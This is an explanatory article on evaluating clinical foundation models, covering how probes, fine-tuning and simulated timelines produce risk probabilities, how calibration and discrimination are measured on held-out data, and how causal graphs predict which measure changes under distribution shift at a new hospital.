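# Evaluating clinical foundation models under distribution shift: causal generalisation and calibration on held-out data

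## Clinical foundation models and the two questions asked of them

A clinical foundation model is a machine-learning model pretrained on a large body of health data and then adapted to many clinical tasks. Pretraining usually needs no labels, because the model learns to predict a hidden part of each record, note or image, often whatever comes next. One pretrained model can then help predict readmission, death in hospital, a future stroke or the type of a tumour, whereas the older practice was to build a separate model for each. In most of these uses, the model outputs a probability for a single patient. Evaluators usually check these probabilities first on held-out patients from the hospitals that supplied the training data. A model can pass that check and still fail at another hospital, or at the same hospital a few years later.

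### Three kinds of model

Structured health records are the coded part of a patient's file: diagnoses, prescriptions, laboratory results, procedures and visits, each with a date. In *Generative Medical Event Models Improve with Scale*, Waxler, Blazek and colleagues (2025) built a family of models called Comet from the records of 118 million patients in Cosmos, a database that pools data from 310 health systems that use Epic's software. Comet represents each patient's history as a sequence of tokens, the units of its input, from a vocabulary of 7,105. A laboratory result takes two tokens, one for the test and one for the decile of its value. A diagnosis takes one to three tokens, and special tokens mark intervals of time, from a few minutes to six months. The models are pretrained to predict the next token.

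Clinical notes are the free text that doctors and nurses write. *Generalist Foundation Models Are Not Clinical Enough for Hospital Operations* (Jiang, Oermann and Chen, 2025) introduces Lang1, a family of language models trained on 80 billion tokens of notes from NYU Langone Health, a hospital system in New York, mixed with 627 billion tokens of internet text. These models are also pretrained to predict the next token, which here is a word or part of a word.

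In *nnFoundation*, Harsy, Wald and colleagues (2026) assembled 2.1 million three-dimensional CT, MRI and PET scans from 125 sources. They used masked autoencoding for pretraining, which blanks out parts of a scan and trains the model to reconstruct them. One reason they give for building foundation models is that earlier radiology models had limited ability to generalise across scanners, institutions and patient populations. Evaluators have to test whether the size and variety of the data solve that problem.

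### From a pretrained model to a probability

This pretraining does not directly produce an estimate of a patient's risk of readmission. Researchers obtain that estimate from a pretrained model in three main ways, each of which can distort the probabilities differently.

The method that takes the least computation is a probe. Researchers freeze the pretrained model, pass each record or scan through it and keep the numbers it outputs, called the representation. They then train a small classifier, typically logistic regression, on those numbers. *CEHR-XGPT* (2025), which presents a foundation model for structured records, describes the technique this way. For brain scans, *Evaluating the Generalization of Neuroimaging Foundation Models on African Brain MRI* (2026) describes a single linear layer that turns the 768 or 864 numbers representing each scan into scores for three classes.

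Small choices in training the probe change its probabilities even though the foundation model stays fixed. *A Benchmark of (MRI-) Foundation Models to Predict IDH Mutational Status* (2026) studies a genetic mutation in glioma, a brain tumour, using a probe that gives more weight to patients with the mutation. The weight is the ratio of negative to positive cases, up to a limit of ten. If one patient in ten has the mutation, the weight is nine. A patient whose scan carries no information about the mutation should then get a probability of 10%, but the weighted probe will give roughly 50% unless someone corrects it afterwards. The African MRI study guards against overconfidence with label smoothing, which trains the probe towards targets slightly short of certainty.

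Fine-tuning changes the weights of the pretrained model itself. For Lang1, Jiang and colleagues rewrote each prediction task as a multiple-choice question placed after the clinical note, and trained the model to produce the letter of the correct answer. They obtained probabilities by normalising the model's raw scores (logits) for the answer letters to sum to one. They stopped training when AUROC, a measure of ranking defined below, no longer improved on validation data, so the quality of the probabilities did not by itself determine the stopping point. Some comparison models, such as GPT-4o, gave no access to raw scores. For those, they sampled ten answers per patient and used the share of each answer as its probability, so every estimate is a multiple of 10%.

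Simulation also relies on counting, and is called "zero-shot" prediction because it needs no task-specific training. Comet takes a patient's history up to some moment, samples a next event from its predicted distribution, adds that event to the history and repeats until it has generated one possible future. It does this many times for each patient. Stanford HAI's *Why 'Zero-Shot' Clinical Predictions Are Risky* (2026) gives the example of a patient who is readmitted in 60 of 100 simulated timelines, and whose estimated risk is therefore 60%. The article warns that this figure describes the simulator, and that only a comparison with real patients can show whether it describes them too.

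Comet generates each timeline up to a set number of tokens, often 2,000, and some timelines reach that limit before the prediction period ends. Waxler and colleagues exclude timelines that stop early without showing the outcome. If 18 of 100 timelines contain a stroke within three years, 72 run past three years without one and 10 stop early without one, the estimate is 18 out of 90, or 20%. The excluded timelines may not be a random sample, because timelines with many medical events reach the token limit soonest. Stanford HAI lists the rate of incomplete timelines among the things developers should report.

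The number of simulated timelines also limits the resolution of the risk estimates. Waxler and colleagues simulated 60 timelines per patient to predict new cases of disease within two years, for outcomes that affect fewer than 1.5% of patients. The smallest nonzero risk that 60 timelines can give is one in 60, about 1.7%, so every patient receives either zero or a figure above the average risk. More timelines would give finer estimates but take more computing time. *Efficient Generative Prediction for EHR Foundation Models* (2026) proposes two estimators, SCOPE and REACH, whose resolution does not depend on the number of timelines. As their full names indicate, they use the conditional probabilities of the outcome along each timeline, whereas the plain method only records whether the outcome occurred.

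### Ranking, calibration and shift

Discrimination is how well a model ranks patients who have the outcome above those who do not. The usual measure is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen patient with the outcome gets a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it, so 0.5 is no better than random ranking and 1 is perfect. If a readmission model has an AUROC of 0.80, the readmitted patient has the higher score in 80% of such pairs.

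Calibration is the agreement between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies. When a well-calibrated model gives patients a 30% risk of readmission, about 30 in 100 of them are readmitted. Evaluators measure miscalibration with metrics such as the calibration intercept, the calibration slope and the expected calibration error.

A model can have good calibration without good discrimination, or the reverse. About 11% of discharges in the NYU readmission data are followed by a readmission within 30 days. A model that gave every discharge a risk of 11% would be calibrated, but its AUROC would be 0.5. Halving every probability from a good model leaves its AUROC unchanged but makes it poorly calibrated.

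An environment is a setting with its own data distribution, such as one hospital, one period or one scanner. Guo, Fries and colleagues (2024) used three environments in *A Multi-Center Study on the Adaptability of a Shared Foundation Model*. They applied a model pretrained on records from Stanford Medicine to data from The Hospital for Sick Children and from MIMIC-IV, a public database of intensive-care records.

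Distribution shift is any difference between the joint distribution of features and outcomes in training and in use, where the features are whatever the model takes as input. A hospital that replaces its MRI scanner may create one for every imaging model it runs. It helps to separate three things that can change:

- The features. A hospital may treat older patients than the training hospitals did, while a patient with any given record has the same risk in both places.
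- The frequency of the outcome. Between 1.78% and 1.93% of the patients in the NYU mortality data died in hospital. In the data that Jiang and colleagues drew from MIMIC-III, an earlier edition of the intensive-care database, the figure is 10.55%. For readmission the difference runs the other way, from about 11% down to 6%.
- The relation between features and outcome. Suppose that doctors at one hospital order a lactate test only when they suspect sepsis, and that another hospital runs the test on every emergency admission. The presence of the test in the record is a strong sign of sepsis at the first hospital and almost none at the second.

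These changes often occur together. Older patients die more often, so a shift in a feature such as age will usually change the frequency of death, even when the relation between the two stays the same. A steady outcome frequency is also weak evidence that nothing else has changed. The share of readmissions in the NYU data stays between 10.81% and 11.29% across all periods from 2013 to 2024, but this doesn't show whether a given phrase in a discharge note still signals the same risk. Causal graphs, which record what influences what, help evaluators work out which kind of shift to expect.

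### The two questions

An evaluator who wants to know whether a clinical foundation model is fit for use has two questions to answer:

1. Do the probabilities match the observed frequencies among new patients from the same hospitals?
2. Does the relation that the model learned hold where equipment, patients, coding and treatment differ?

The first question is about in-sample calibration. Here, "in-sample" refers to the distribution. The developers test the model on new patients, whose records they kept out of training, from the same environments as the training patients. Calibration on the training records themselves would be weak evidence, because a large model can fit those records closely regardless of how it performs on others.

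The second question is about causal generalisation, which means performing well in new environments because the model relies on relations to the outcome that do not change between them. Good performance alone is therefore not enough. *Generalization in Healthcare AI* (2024) defines generalisability as performing consistently well across healthcare settings, patient populations and types of clinical note. A model could meet that standard at two hospitals only because both share a coding habit, and then fail at a third hospital without it. A stable feature has the same relation to the outcome in every environment considered. A shortcut, such as the lactate order, predicts the outcome in the training environments through a relation that need not hold elsewhere.

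Causal generalisation is a claim about stable prediction only, although "causal" in medicine usually refers to the effects of treatment. A prescription for metformin, a diabetes drug, may predict later kidney disease in every hospital, because diabetes damages kidneys and people with diabetes take metformin. A model that relies on the prescription may therefore predict well everywhere, but it would be a serious mistake to conclude that stopping the drug protects the kidneys. Estimating what would have happened under a different treatment is a separate task with separate assumptions. *Generating Counterfactual Patient Timelines from Real-World Data* (2026) takes a step towards that task. It uses a model to simulate seven-day outcomes for patients hospitalised with COVID-19 and examines how the outcomes change under modifications. Waxler and colleagues leave questions such as "what if metformin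 were initiated today?" to future work on Comet.

A random split is the standard way to hold out patients, but it can answer only the first question. Comet's developers randomly assigned 90% of patients to training and kept 10% for evaluation. Cosmos merges each person's records from different health systems, so this split should keep the same person from appearing on both sides. But both groups come from the same 310 health systems and the same years, 2012 to 2025, with the same mixture of laboratories, billing rules and treatment habits. If a lactate order signals sepsis among the training patients, it signals sepsis equally strongly among the test patients, apart from chance variation. A model that relies on the order therefore scores as well as it would if the relation were physiological. A larger test set does not help, because it only gives a more precise estimate of performance on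 the same mixture.

Reporting results by hospital does not solve this problem either if every hospital supplied training data. *Generalization in Healthcare AI* compares readmission predictions across four hospitals and several patient groups, but the model, ClinicLLM, was trained on notes from all four. The comparison can show that the answer to the first question is worse at one hospital than at another, which a pooled figure would hide, but it does not answer the second question.

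Answering the second question requires test data from an environment that the training data did not cover, such as a later time period. Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Health system-scale language models are all-purpose prediction engines*, pointed out that a hospital always uses a model on patients who arrive after the training data end, and added a test set of later notes to their random one. Waxler and colleagues list the same kind of split as future work for Comet.

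With a foundation model, though, it is harder to establish that training "did not cover" an environment, because there are two rounds of training and an environment can be absent from one and present in the other. The Lang1 evaluation includes readmission notes from June to December 2021, later than any of the labelled notes used for fine-tuning. But the pretraining notes run to 2023, so only the 2024 test set is later than both. Conversely, the scans in the African MRI study may be new to the pretrained model, but the probe that turns its output into probabilities has been fitted to patients from the same cohort. The study uses five-fold cross-validation, which repeatedly fits the probe on four fifths of a cohort and tests it on the remaining fifth. The same applies to Guo and colleagues' experiments with continued pretraining on local records. Once a hospital's own data have entered the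 training, held-out patients from that hospital are in-distribution, and a test on them answers the first question for that hospital.

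## Measuring calibration on held-out data from the training hospitals

Clinicians often act on the size of a risk, so a model that ranks patients well can still lead to bad decisions. Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues (2019), in *Calibration*, give the example of two models of ten-year cardiovascular risk compared on 2 million patients in the United Kingdom. NICE Framingham had an AUROC of 0.776 and QRISK2-2011 had 0.771, so Framingham ranked patients very slightly better, but it overestimated risk. If doctors treat everyone with a predicted risk of at least 20%, QRISK2 selects 110 of every 1,000 men aged 35 to 74, and Framingham 206.

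### Splitting the data

The first step is to split the data into training and test sets. In a readmission dataset, a patient with five admissions contributes five rows. If developers split the rows at random, some of that patient's rows will probably end up in the training set and others in the test set. The model may then do better on this patient than on one it has never seen. Developers can prevent this by assigning all of a patient's rows to the same set.

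A foundation model needs the same separation between pretraining, the probe and the final test. *FoMoH* (Pang, Jeanselme and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of models for structured records, used manual and automated checks to stop data leaking between these stages. It also kept each outcome at its natural frequency. Some evaluators discard most of the patients without the outcome to get a balanced test set. This hardly affects AUROC, but it raises the observed frequency, so a calibrated model appears to underestimate risk.

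### The curve, the intercept and the slope

A calibration curve plots predicted risk on the horizontal axis and observed frequency on the vertical axis. The evaluator can sort patients into ten equal groups by predicted risk and plot one point per group, or fit a smooth curve through the individual outcomes. A perfectly calibrated model's curve lies on the diagonal. Where the curve runs below the diagonal, the model overestimates risk.

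The calibration slope and intercept summarise the curve in two numbers. Both come from a logistic regression of the outcome on the model's own prediction $\hat p$, expressed as a logit, the logarithm of the odds:

$$\operatorname{logit} P(Y=1) = \alpha + \beta \operatorname{logit}(\hat p), \qquad \operatorname{logit}(p) = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

The slope, $\beta$, is ideally 1. A slope below 1 means that the predictions are too extreme, and a slope above 1 means that they are too moderate. With a slope of 0.5 and $\alpha = 0$, patients with a predicted risk of 90% have a real risk of 75%, and those predicted at 10% have a real risk of 25%. A prediction of 50% matches the real risk, which fits the remark in *Perioperative risk scores* (Bedford, Redfern and colleagues, 2024) that such a model may still be reliable for patients at medium risk.

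To calculate the intercept, the evaluator usually fixes $\beta$ at 1 and estimates only $\alpha$. The ideal value is 0, and a negative value means the model overestimates risk on average. Van Calster and colleagues illustrate both numbers with a model of coronary artery disease that researchers tested in Innsbruck, outside the hospitals that supplied its training data. The intercept was −1.04 and the slope was 0.63. This intercept multiplies the predicted odds by about 0.35, which would turn a prediction of 50% into 26%.

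For some foundation models, the calibration intercept is worth checking even on held-out patients from the training hospitals. Van Calster and colleagues consider it irrelevant there because they expect the average prediction to match the event rate. That is a fair assumption for ordinary logistic regression, which forces the two to agree on its training data. But a probe that gives extra weight to patients with the outcome will overestimate risk even at the hospital where it was trained, and a simulator that counts outcomes in generated timelines has never had its average prediction fitted to the outcome.

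### ECE, ICI and the Brier score

The expected calibration error (ECE) condenses the distance between the curve and the diagonal into one number. The evaluator divides the predictions into $B$ bins, takes the gap between mean prediction $\bar p_b$ and observed frequency $\bar y_b$ in each bin, and weights it by the bin's share of the $N$ patients:

$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{b=1}^{B} \frac{n_b}{N}\,\lvert \bar y_b - \bar p_b \rvert$$

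The following invented example has 1,000 patients and four bins of equal width.

| Predicted risk | Patients | Mean prediction | Patients with the outcome | Observed frequency | Gap | Share × gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–25% | 700 | 10% | 84 | 12% | 0.02 | 0.014 |
| 25–50% | 200 | 35% | 70 | 35% | 0.00 | 0.000 |
| 50–75% | 80 | 60% | 44 | 55% | 0.05 | 0.004 |
| 75–100% | 20 | 85% | 13 | 65% | 0.20 | 0.004 |

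The last column adds up to an ECE of 0.022. The largest error, 20 percentage points, is in the highest-risk group, but that group has so few patients that its error adds no more to the total than the 5-point error in the row above. A model can therefore have a low ECE and still make serious errors for the patients whom doctors are most likely to treat.

The ECE also depends on how patients are binned. If the evaluator put all 1,000 patients into a single bin, the mean prediction would be 20.5%, the observed frequency 21.1% and the ECE only 0.006, because errors in opposite directions cancel within a bin. The same can happen unintentionally when an outcome is rare. *SCALE* (2026), which evaluates probes on foundation models for pathology images, uses 15 bins of equal width, so the first bin covers risks up to 6.7%. For an outcome that affects 2% of patients, nearly everyone may fall into that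 bin. Bins with equal numbers of patients avoid the problem.

With more bins, each one holds fewer patients, so its observed frequency is noisier. The formula takes absolute values, so chance deviations in either direction count as error. For the table above, a perfectly calibrated model would have an ECE of about 0.016 on average through chance alone, so 0.022 is weak evidence of miscalibration. With 10,000 patients, this average would fall to about 0.005.

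The integrated calibration index (ICI) replaces the bins with a smoothed calibration curve $\hat c$ and averages the distance between the curve and each patient's prediction:

$$\mathrm{ICI} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \lvert \hat c(\hat p_i) - \hat p_i \rvert$$

This removes the arbitrary bin edges, but the evaluator must still choose how much to smooth. Ebrahim (2026) points out in *Tabular foundation models are not a shortcut to calibrated clinical risk prediction* that the ICI also needs a large test set to be precise.

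The Brier score is the mean squared difference between the prediction and the outcome $y_i$, which is 1 or 0:

$$\mathrm{Brier} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} (\hat p_i - y_i)^2$$

A lower Brier score is better, but the score reflects both calibration and discrimination, and it can be low simply because the outcome is rare. A model that predicts the event rate $\pi$ for every patient has a Brier score of $\pi(1-\pi)$, which is 0.098 for an outcome that affects 11% of patients and 0.018 for one that affects 1.8%.

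Because of this mixture, the Brier score and ECE can rank models differently. *A hierarchical machine learning model for predicting self-harm and suicidal behaviour* compares four models for hospital patients with schizophrenia. The hierarchical model had the second-best Brier score (0.141) but the worst ECE (0.118). Its predictions were far too moderate, with a slope of 2.69, which helps to explain the difference. However, the ordering by ECE is uncertain because the intervals are wide. The best model's ECE was 0.068, with a 95% interval from 0.059 to 0.142.

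### Levels of calibration

"Calibrated" can mean several things, and the measures above test different ones. Van Calster and colleagues arrange them in four levels, from the least to the most demanding:

- Mean calibration is agreement on average. The mean prediction equals the overall frequency of the outcome.
- Weak calibration requires an intercept of 0 and a slope of 1.
- Moderate calibration is agreement at each predicted value. Among patients with a prediction of $r$, a fraction $r$ have the outcome, or $P(Y=1 \mid \hat p = r) = r$ for every $r$ that the model gives.
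- Strong calibration is agreement for every combination of features. Among patients with the features $x$, the frequency equals the prediction, or $P(Y=1 \mid X = x) = \hat p(x)$.

*Recalibration Methods for Improved Clinical Utility of Risk Scores* notes that each level of calibration generally implies the levels before it. The reverse is not true, and Van Calster and colleagues warn that a model's calibration curve can stray from the diagonal even when its intercept is near 0 and its slope is near 1. ECE and ICI are meant to measure departures from moderate calibration.

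Even moderate calibration does not guarantee that a model is useful. A model that predicts the overall readmission rate of 11% for every discharge is moderately calibrated, because the observed frequency at its only predicted value is also 11%. Its ECE is zero apart from chance variation, and its calibration slope cannot be estimated because its predictions do not vary. The model would not help a nurse decide which patients to telephone after discharge.

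Consistent with this, *Artificial Intelligence in Arthroplasty*, a review of AI in joint replacement, states that moderate calibration is the level that guarantees non-harmful decisions. With the constant model, the nurse calls everyone if her risk threshold is 10% and no one if it is 20%. She could have done either without a model. Moderate calibration therefore keeps her from doing worse than these simple policies, but only discrimination can help her do better.

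Strong calibration matters because patients with the same prediction may have quite different risks. Suppose a model predicts a 20% risk of readmission for two equally large groups, but 10% of the group with normal kidney function return to hospital and 30% of the group with poor kidney function do. The prediction matches the average across both groups, but it is too high for the first and too low for the second. Van Calster, Nieboer and colleagues, in *A calibration hierarchy for risk models*, say that strong calibration occurs "only in utopia", since it requires the right risk for every possible patient.

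An evaluator can still check calibration within a few important groups. *SCALE* divides its test images by how many of seven pathologists agreed on the label, and computes ECE separately for high, medium and low agreement. For every model, calibration error was concentrated in the images on which only three or four pathologists agreed, which a single ECE for the whole test set would not have shown.

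### Few events and the choice of probe

The precision of a calibration measurement often depends more on the number of patients with the outcome than on the total number of patients. Van Calster and colleagues cite a suggested minimum of 200 patients with the outcome and 200 without it for a precise calibration curve. If 11% of discharges lead to readmission, a test set must include about 1,800 discharges to contain 200 readmissions. If 1.8% of patients die in hospital, it must include about 11,000 patients to contain 200 deaths. For test sets below the minimum, they consider it defensible to report only the calibration intercept and slope.

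A statistical test is a poor substitute for these estimates. The Hosmer–Lemeshow test compares expected and observed events in groups of patients and returns a p-value, which gives neither the size nor the direction of the error. It also misses many errors. When Ebrahim simulated patients whose true risks were known, the test detected a true ICI of 0.01 in only 35% of cases, so a non-significant result doesn't establish that a model is calibrated.

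Few events are also a problem when fitting the model. Ebrahim compared three foundation models for tables with a logistic regression designed to stay stable when events are few. These foundation models are pretrained on simulated tables rather than patients' records, but like clinical foundation models, they must learn probabilities from a limited number of labels. When the regression was fitted to 200 patients with an event rate of 10%, its median calibration slope was between 0.72 and 0.75, which means its predictions were too extreme.

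Even 3,000 patients were often too few for good calibration. Ebrahim counted how often a fitted model came close to the true risks in its average, intercept and slope. The regression and two of the foundation models did so in 63% to 83% of samples at event rates of 10% and 30%, but in only 35% to 50% at a rate of 3%. The third foundation model did much worse. A clinical probe often has to fit several hundred numbers per patient, so there is little reason to expect it to need fewer labels.

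The same pretrained model can look well or badly calibrated depending on the probe. Class weights shift the average prediction, while label smoothing and regularisation, which penalises large coefficients, pull predictions away from 0 and 1. ECE therefore measures the calibration of the pretrained model and its probe together. The PRISM study found that even the ranking of foundation models by calibration depends on the probe, so anyone comparing two pretrained models should fit the probes in the same way and report how they did so.

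### Temperature scaling

If a model's probabilities are too extreme or too moderate, the developer can often improve them without retraining. Temperature scaling divides the logit $z$, the raw score from which the model computes its probability, by one fitted number $T$:

$$\hat p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z/T}}$$

A temperature $T$ above 1 moves every probability towards 50%, and one below 1 moves it away. The developer usually chooses the $T$ that minimises the log loss, a penalty that grows steeply when the model gives a low probability to what happened.

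If the same patients are used to fit $T$ and to compute the final ECE, the correction will look better than it is. *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026), a study of medical question answering, avoids this by splitting its held-out data in half, fitting two other corrections on one half and reporting ECE on the other. One of these corrections is Platt scaling, which fits an intercept as well as a slope.

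In a binary task, temperature scaling cannot change the ranking of patients, so AUROC stays the same. It divides every patient's logit by the same positive number, which preserves their order, and a higher logit always gives a higher probability. With three or more classes, the ranking can change, because the probability of one class also depends on the logits of the others. For example, if one patient has logits 1, 0 and 0 and another has logits 2, 2 and −10, their probabilities for the first class are 58% and 50% at a temperature of 1, but 39% and 49% at a temperature of 4.

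Temperature scaling adjusts only one number, so it can't correct every calibration error. A logit of 0 stays at 0 at any temperature, so a weighted probe that wrongly gives a patient a 50% risk will still give 50% after scaling. Correcting that error requires changing the intercept. For rare outcomes, where almost all logits are negative, changing the temperature also shifts the average prediction. One of Ebrahim's foundation models, TabICLv2, has a default temperature of 0.9. When it had learned from 3,000 patients with an event rate of 3%, its average prediction was about 2.4%. In separate runs at an event rate of 10%, raising the temperature to 1.0 brought its predictions closer to the true risks.

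### The FoMoH benchmark for structured records

Pang and colleagues built FoMoH partly because most earlier benchmarks of models for health records measured only AUROC. They used records from 1986 to 2023 for about 5.3 million patients at Columbia University Irving Medical Center in New York.

The benchmark has 14 tasks. Three concern a hospital stay: death in hospital, readmission within 30 days and a stay of more than seven days. For death and length of stay, the model makes its prediction 48 hours after admission. The other 11 concern the onset of a disease or an acute event, including cancers, autoimmune conditions and type 2 diabetes. For these, Pang and colleagues selected patients already at risk, which makes the task harder than picking out future cases from the general population.

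Pang and colleagues compared six foundation models, each of which has about 120 million parameters and represents each patient as 768 numbers. They evaluated the models with linear probes and measured both calibration and discrimination. They also compared performance between patient groups, including groups that differ in how much healthcare they use.

In a benchmark that keeps outcomes at their natural frequency, a low ECE for a rare disease can be little evidence that a probe is useful. If one patient in 1,000 develops the disease and the probe gives everyone a risk near zero, the mean prediction is at most about 0.001 below the observed frequency. The ECE is then tiny even though the probe gives no patient a high risk.

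An ECE therefore needs to be reported with the event rate and the AUROC. An average ECE over many tasks is particularly hard to interpret, because a model can get a low average from rare diseases that it cannot predict. Ebrahim allows for this by setting a stricter margin for rare outcomes. He treats differences in ICI of up to 0.01 as negligible at event rates of 10% and 30%, but only up to 0.003 at a rate of 3%.

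### Frequencies from simulated timelines

Models that simulate patients' futures need the same calibration measurement, although their output already looks like a frequency. Bedi, Fries and Shah (2026) discuss how to read these frequencies in *How to interpret ‘zero-shot’ results from generative EHR models*, a commentary in *Nature Medicine*. Their summary for Stanford HAI gives the example of 60 readmissions in 100 simulated timelines. That 60% is a trustworthy estimate of risk only if about 60% of the patients who receive it are readmitted.

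Running more simulations cannot establish that a model is calibrated. Ten thousand timelines would estimate the simulator's own readmission frequency very precisely, but if the simulator generates too many readmissions, that estimate will be too high. Bedi, Fries and Shah warn that doctors who treat the output as a prediction may overtreat patients at low risk or miss those at high risk.

Running too few simulations adds its own calibration error. *CEHR-XGPT* generates 50 timelines per patient and replaces any that end too early. Suppose a simulator is exactly right and every patient in a group has a risk of 10%. With 50 timelines each, about 12% of these patients will get an estimate of 16% or more by chance. The estimates are more spread out than the real risks, which pushes the calibration slope below 1. Some patients will also get an estimate of zero, whose logit is undefined, so the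 evaluator has to adjust those estimates before computing the slope. *CEHR-XGPT* scores its simulated probabilities with AUROC and a second measure of ranking, and neither would detect a simulator whose risks were all double the true values.

Bedi, Fries and Shah propose five criteria for evaluating these models:

1. Performance by frequency. Developers should report results for rare and common events separately, since good results on common events can conceal failure on rare ones.
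2. Calibration. A predicted risk of 30% should correspond to 30% of patients having the outcome.
3. Timeline completion. Developers should report how often the model fails to generate a full timeline.
4. Shortcut audits. Evaluators should check whether the forecasts rely on administrative traces, such as discharge codes, when they should rely on medical conditions.
5. Out-of-distribution validation. Evaluators should test the model on fundamentally different patient populations without retraining it.

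An evaluator can check the first three on held-out patients from the training hospitals. The fifth needs patients from other hospitals. A shortcut audit has to examine what the model relies on, because a shortcut that works at the training hospitals will not worsen calibration there.

### What a good result licenses

A training hospital can trust a model's probabilities for new patients from the same distribution if the test set has enough events, no records from the test patients were used at any stage of training, the calibration curve lies close to the diagonal, and the AUROC is well above 0.5. If the model gives 200 such patients a risk of 20% each, staff can plan for about 40 of them to have the outcome.

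That conclusion depends on the data being drawn from the same distribution. In the kidney example, 20% was right only because the two groups were the same size. At a hospital where three quarters of the patients with that prediction have poor kidney function, 25% of them would return, even if the risk within each group were unchanged.

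## Predicting which measure should change at a new hospital

An evaluator can often predict a failure like the one in the kidney example before any test data arrive. If they know what causes what among the features and the outcome, and which of these variables the new hospital affects, they can say whether to expect a change in calibration, AUROC, both or neither.

### A causal graph with an environment variable

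A causal graph has a node for each variable and an arrow from each cause to each of its direct effects. *A Causal Framework for Mitigating Data Shifts in Healthcare* (Butler, Riley and colleagues, 2026) adds a square node for the environment. Its values are only labels, such as 1 for hospital A and 2 for hospital B. An arrow from the environment to a variable means that the variable may arise differently in the two hospitals. Leaving out the arrow assumes that the variable has the same distribution in both hospitals for given values of its causes.

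An evaluator can draw such a graph in four steps:

1. Write down the outcome and the features that the model uses.
2. Add unobserved variables that influence several of them, such as the severity of a disease.
3. Draw an arrow from each cause to its direct effects.
4. Go through the variables one at a time, and draw an arrow from the environment to each one that the new hospital affects directly.

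Knowing where differences usually come from helps with the last step. Butler and colleagues sort these differences into three groups. The population may differ in age or illness. Hospitals may differ in whom they admit, how they treat patients and how they take measurements. The definition of a condition may also differ. When Sepsis-3 replaced Sepsis-2, the criteria moved from signs of inflammation to signs of organ dysfunction, so a different set of patients counted as having sepsis.

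One of their case studies is a model that predicts severe dementia within two years. Its features are a protein biomarker and whether the patient takes donepezil, a drug for the symptoms of Alzheimer's disease. Neurodegeneration, which the data do not record, influences both features and the outcome. Clinics also differ in how early they prescribe the drug. With $N$ for neurodegeneration, $B$ for the biomarker, $D$ for donepezil, $Y$ for the outcome and $E$ for the environment, the graph is:

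$$E \rightarrow D \leftarrow N \rightarrow Y, \qquad N \rightarrow B$$

Some clinics prescribe donepezil only to patients with advanced symptoms, so a prescription there is a sign that severe dementia is near. A model trained at one of these clinics will overestimate the risk of patients who take the drug at a clinic that prescribes it at the first signs of dementia. In the causal diagram, the environment has no arrow to the biomarker, so Butler and colleagues expect the biomarker's relation to the outcome to hold at the new clinic. They would use the biomarker alone unless they had data from the new clinic to adjust for its prescribing policy.

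The environment can also act through admission. In another of their examples, heart failure and severe asthma are independent in the general population, but either can lead to admission. Inpatients without asthma therefore tend to have worse heart failure than inpatients with it, and a model trained on inpatients predicts a lower risk of readmission for those with asthma. The association between the two conditions will be different at a hospital that admits milder cases. Here the environment's arrow points to admission, which is easy to overlook because every patient in the data was admitted.

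Comparing the features' distributions at the two hospitals can't replace the causal graph, because different causes can produce the same statistical change. Butler and colleagues imagine a sepsis model that fails at a second hospital, where the input data look different. The investigators give more weight to training patients who resemble the new ones, but this barely helps because the two hospitals use different monitors, which would give different readings for the same patient. The solution is to calibrate the measurements. Butler and colleagues also warn that causal graphs of real systems are often wrong or incomplete, which can make predictions based on them wrong too.

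### Van Amsterdam's two theorems

Using graphs of this kind, van Amsterdam (2025), in *A causal viewpoint on prediction model performance under changes in case-mix*, proved two theorems about case-mix shift. He defines it as a change in the distribution of the cause while the mechanism that produces the effect stays the same. Which variable shifts therefore depends on the direction of causation:

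- The features $X$ cause the outcome, so the graph is $E \rightarrow X \rightarrow Y$. This is typical of prognosis, such as predicting a cardiovascular event within ten years from age and diabetes.
- The outcome causes the features, so the graph is $E \rightarrow Y \rightarrow X$. This is typical of diagnosis, such as detecting a stroke on a CT scan.

Calibration depends on how often the outcome occurs among patients with given features, $P(Y \mid X)$. Discrimination depends on how the features are distributed among patients with the outcome and among those without it, $P(X \mid Y)$. Under each graph, one of these distributions stays fixed.

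The calibration theorem applies when the features cause the outcome. Suppose a model $f$ gives the correct risk for every combination of features at the training hospital, and every combination at the new hospital also occurs at the training hospital. The model is then perfectly calibrated at the new hospital too. To prove this, van Amsterdam takes the gap between the prediction and the real risk for each combination $x$, and averages it over the patients of environment $E$:

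$$\text{average error in } E = \mathbb{E}_{X \sim P_E(X)} \,\bigl|\, f(X) - P(Y=1 \mid X) \,\bigr|$$

Moving to the new hospital changes how common each combination is, and therefore its weight in the average. The gap for each combination stays the same because $P(Y \mid X)$ does not change. All the gaps are zero, so their average is zero whatever the weights.

The AUROC theorem applies when the outcome causes the features. If each hospital has some patients with the outcome and some without it, the model has the same sensitivity, specificity and AUROC at both. Sensitivity is the share of patients with the outcome whose score exceeds a threshold. These patients' features have the same distribution at both hospitals, so their scores do too, and the same share exceeds the threshold. Specificity stays the same by the same argument, applied to patients without the outcome. AUROC compares scores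 between the two groups, so it also stays the same. The theorem holds for any model, including a badly calibrated one.

Each theorem covers one measure, and the other will usually change. When the outcome causes the features, a higher prevalence raises the actual risk for patients with the same features, so a previously calibrated model underestimates it. When the features cause the outcome, AUROC can rise or fall, depending on how widely patients' risks are spread. Van Amsterdam notes that it rises when fewer patients have risks near 50%.

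Neither theorem covers a graph in which a third variable causes both the features and the outcome. For example, smoking causes both yellow fingers and lung cancer. If a model predicts lung cancer from yellow fingers, its calibration and AUROC can both change if the new hospital has more smokers.

### Three worked examples

Each invented example below has one feature with two values, so the model gives only two predictions. Both are exactly right at hospital A, and hospital B then uses the same model.

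| Example | Hospital | Outcome frequency | Predictions | Real risks | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis | A | 10% | 47% and 2% | 47% and 2% | 0.85 |
| Diagnosis | B | 30% | 47% and 2% | 77% and 9% | 0.85 |
| Prognosis | A | 12% | 40% and 5% | 40% and 5% | 0.765 |
| Prognosis | B | 26% | 40% and 5% | 40% and 5% | 0.718 |
| Shortcut | A | 20% | 67% and 5% | 67% and 5% | 0.85 |
| Shortcut | B | 20% | 67% and 5% | 20% and 20% | 0.50 |

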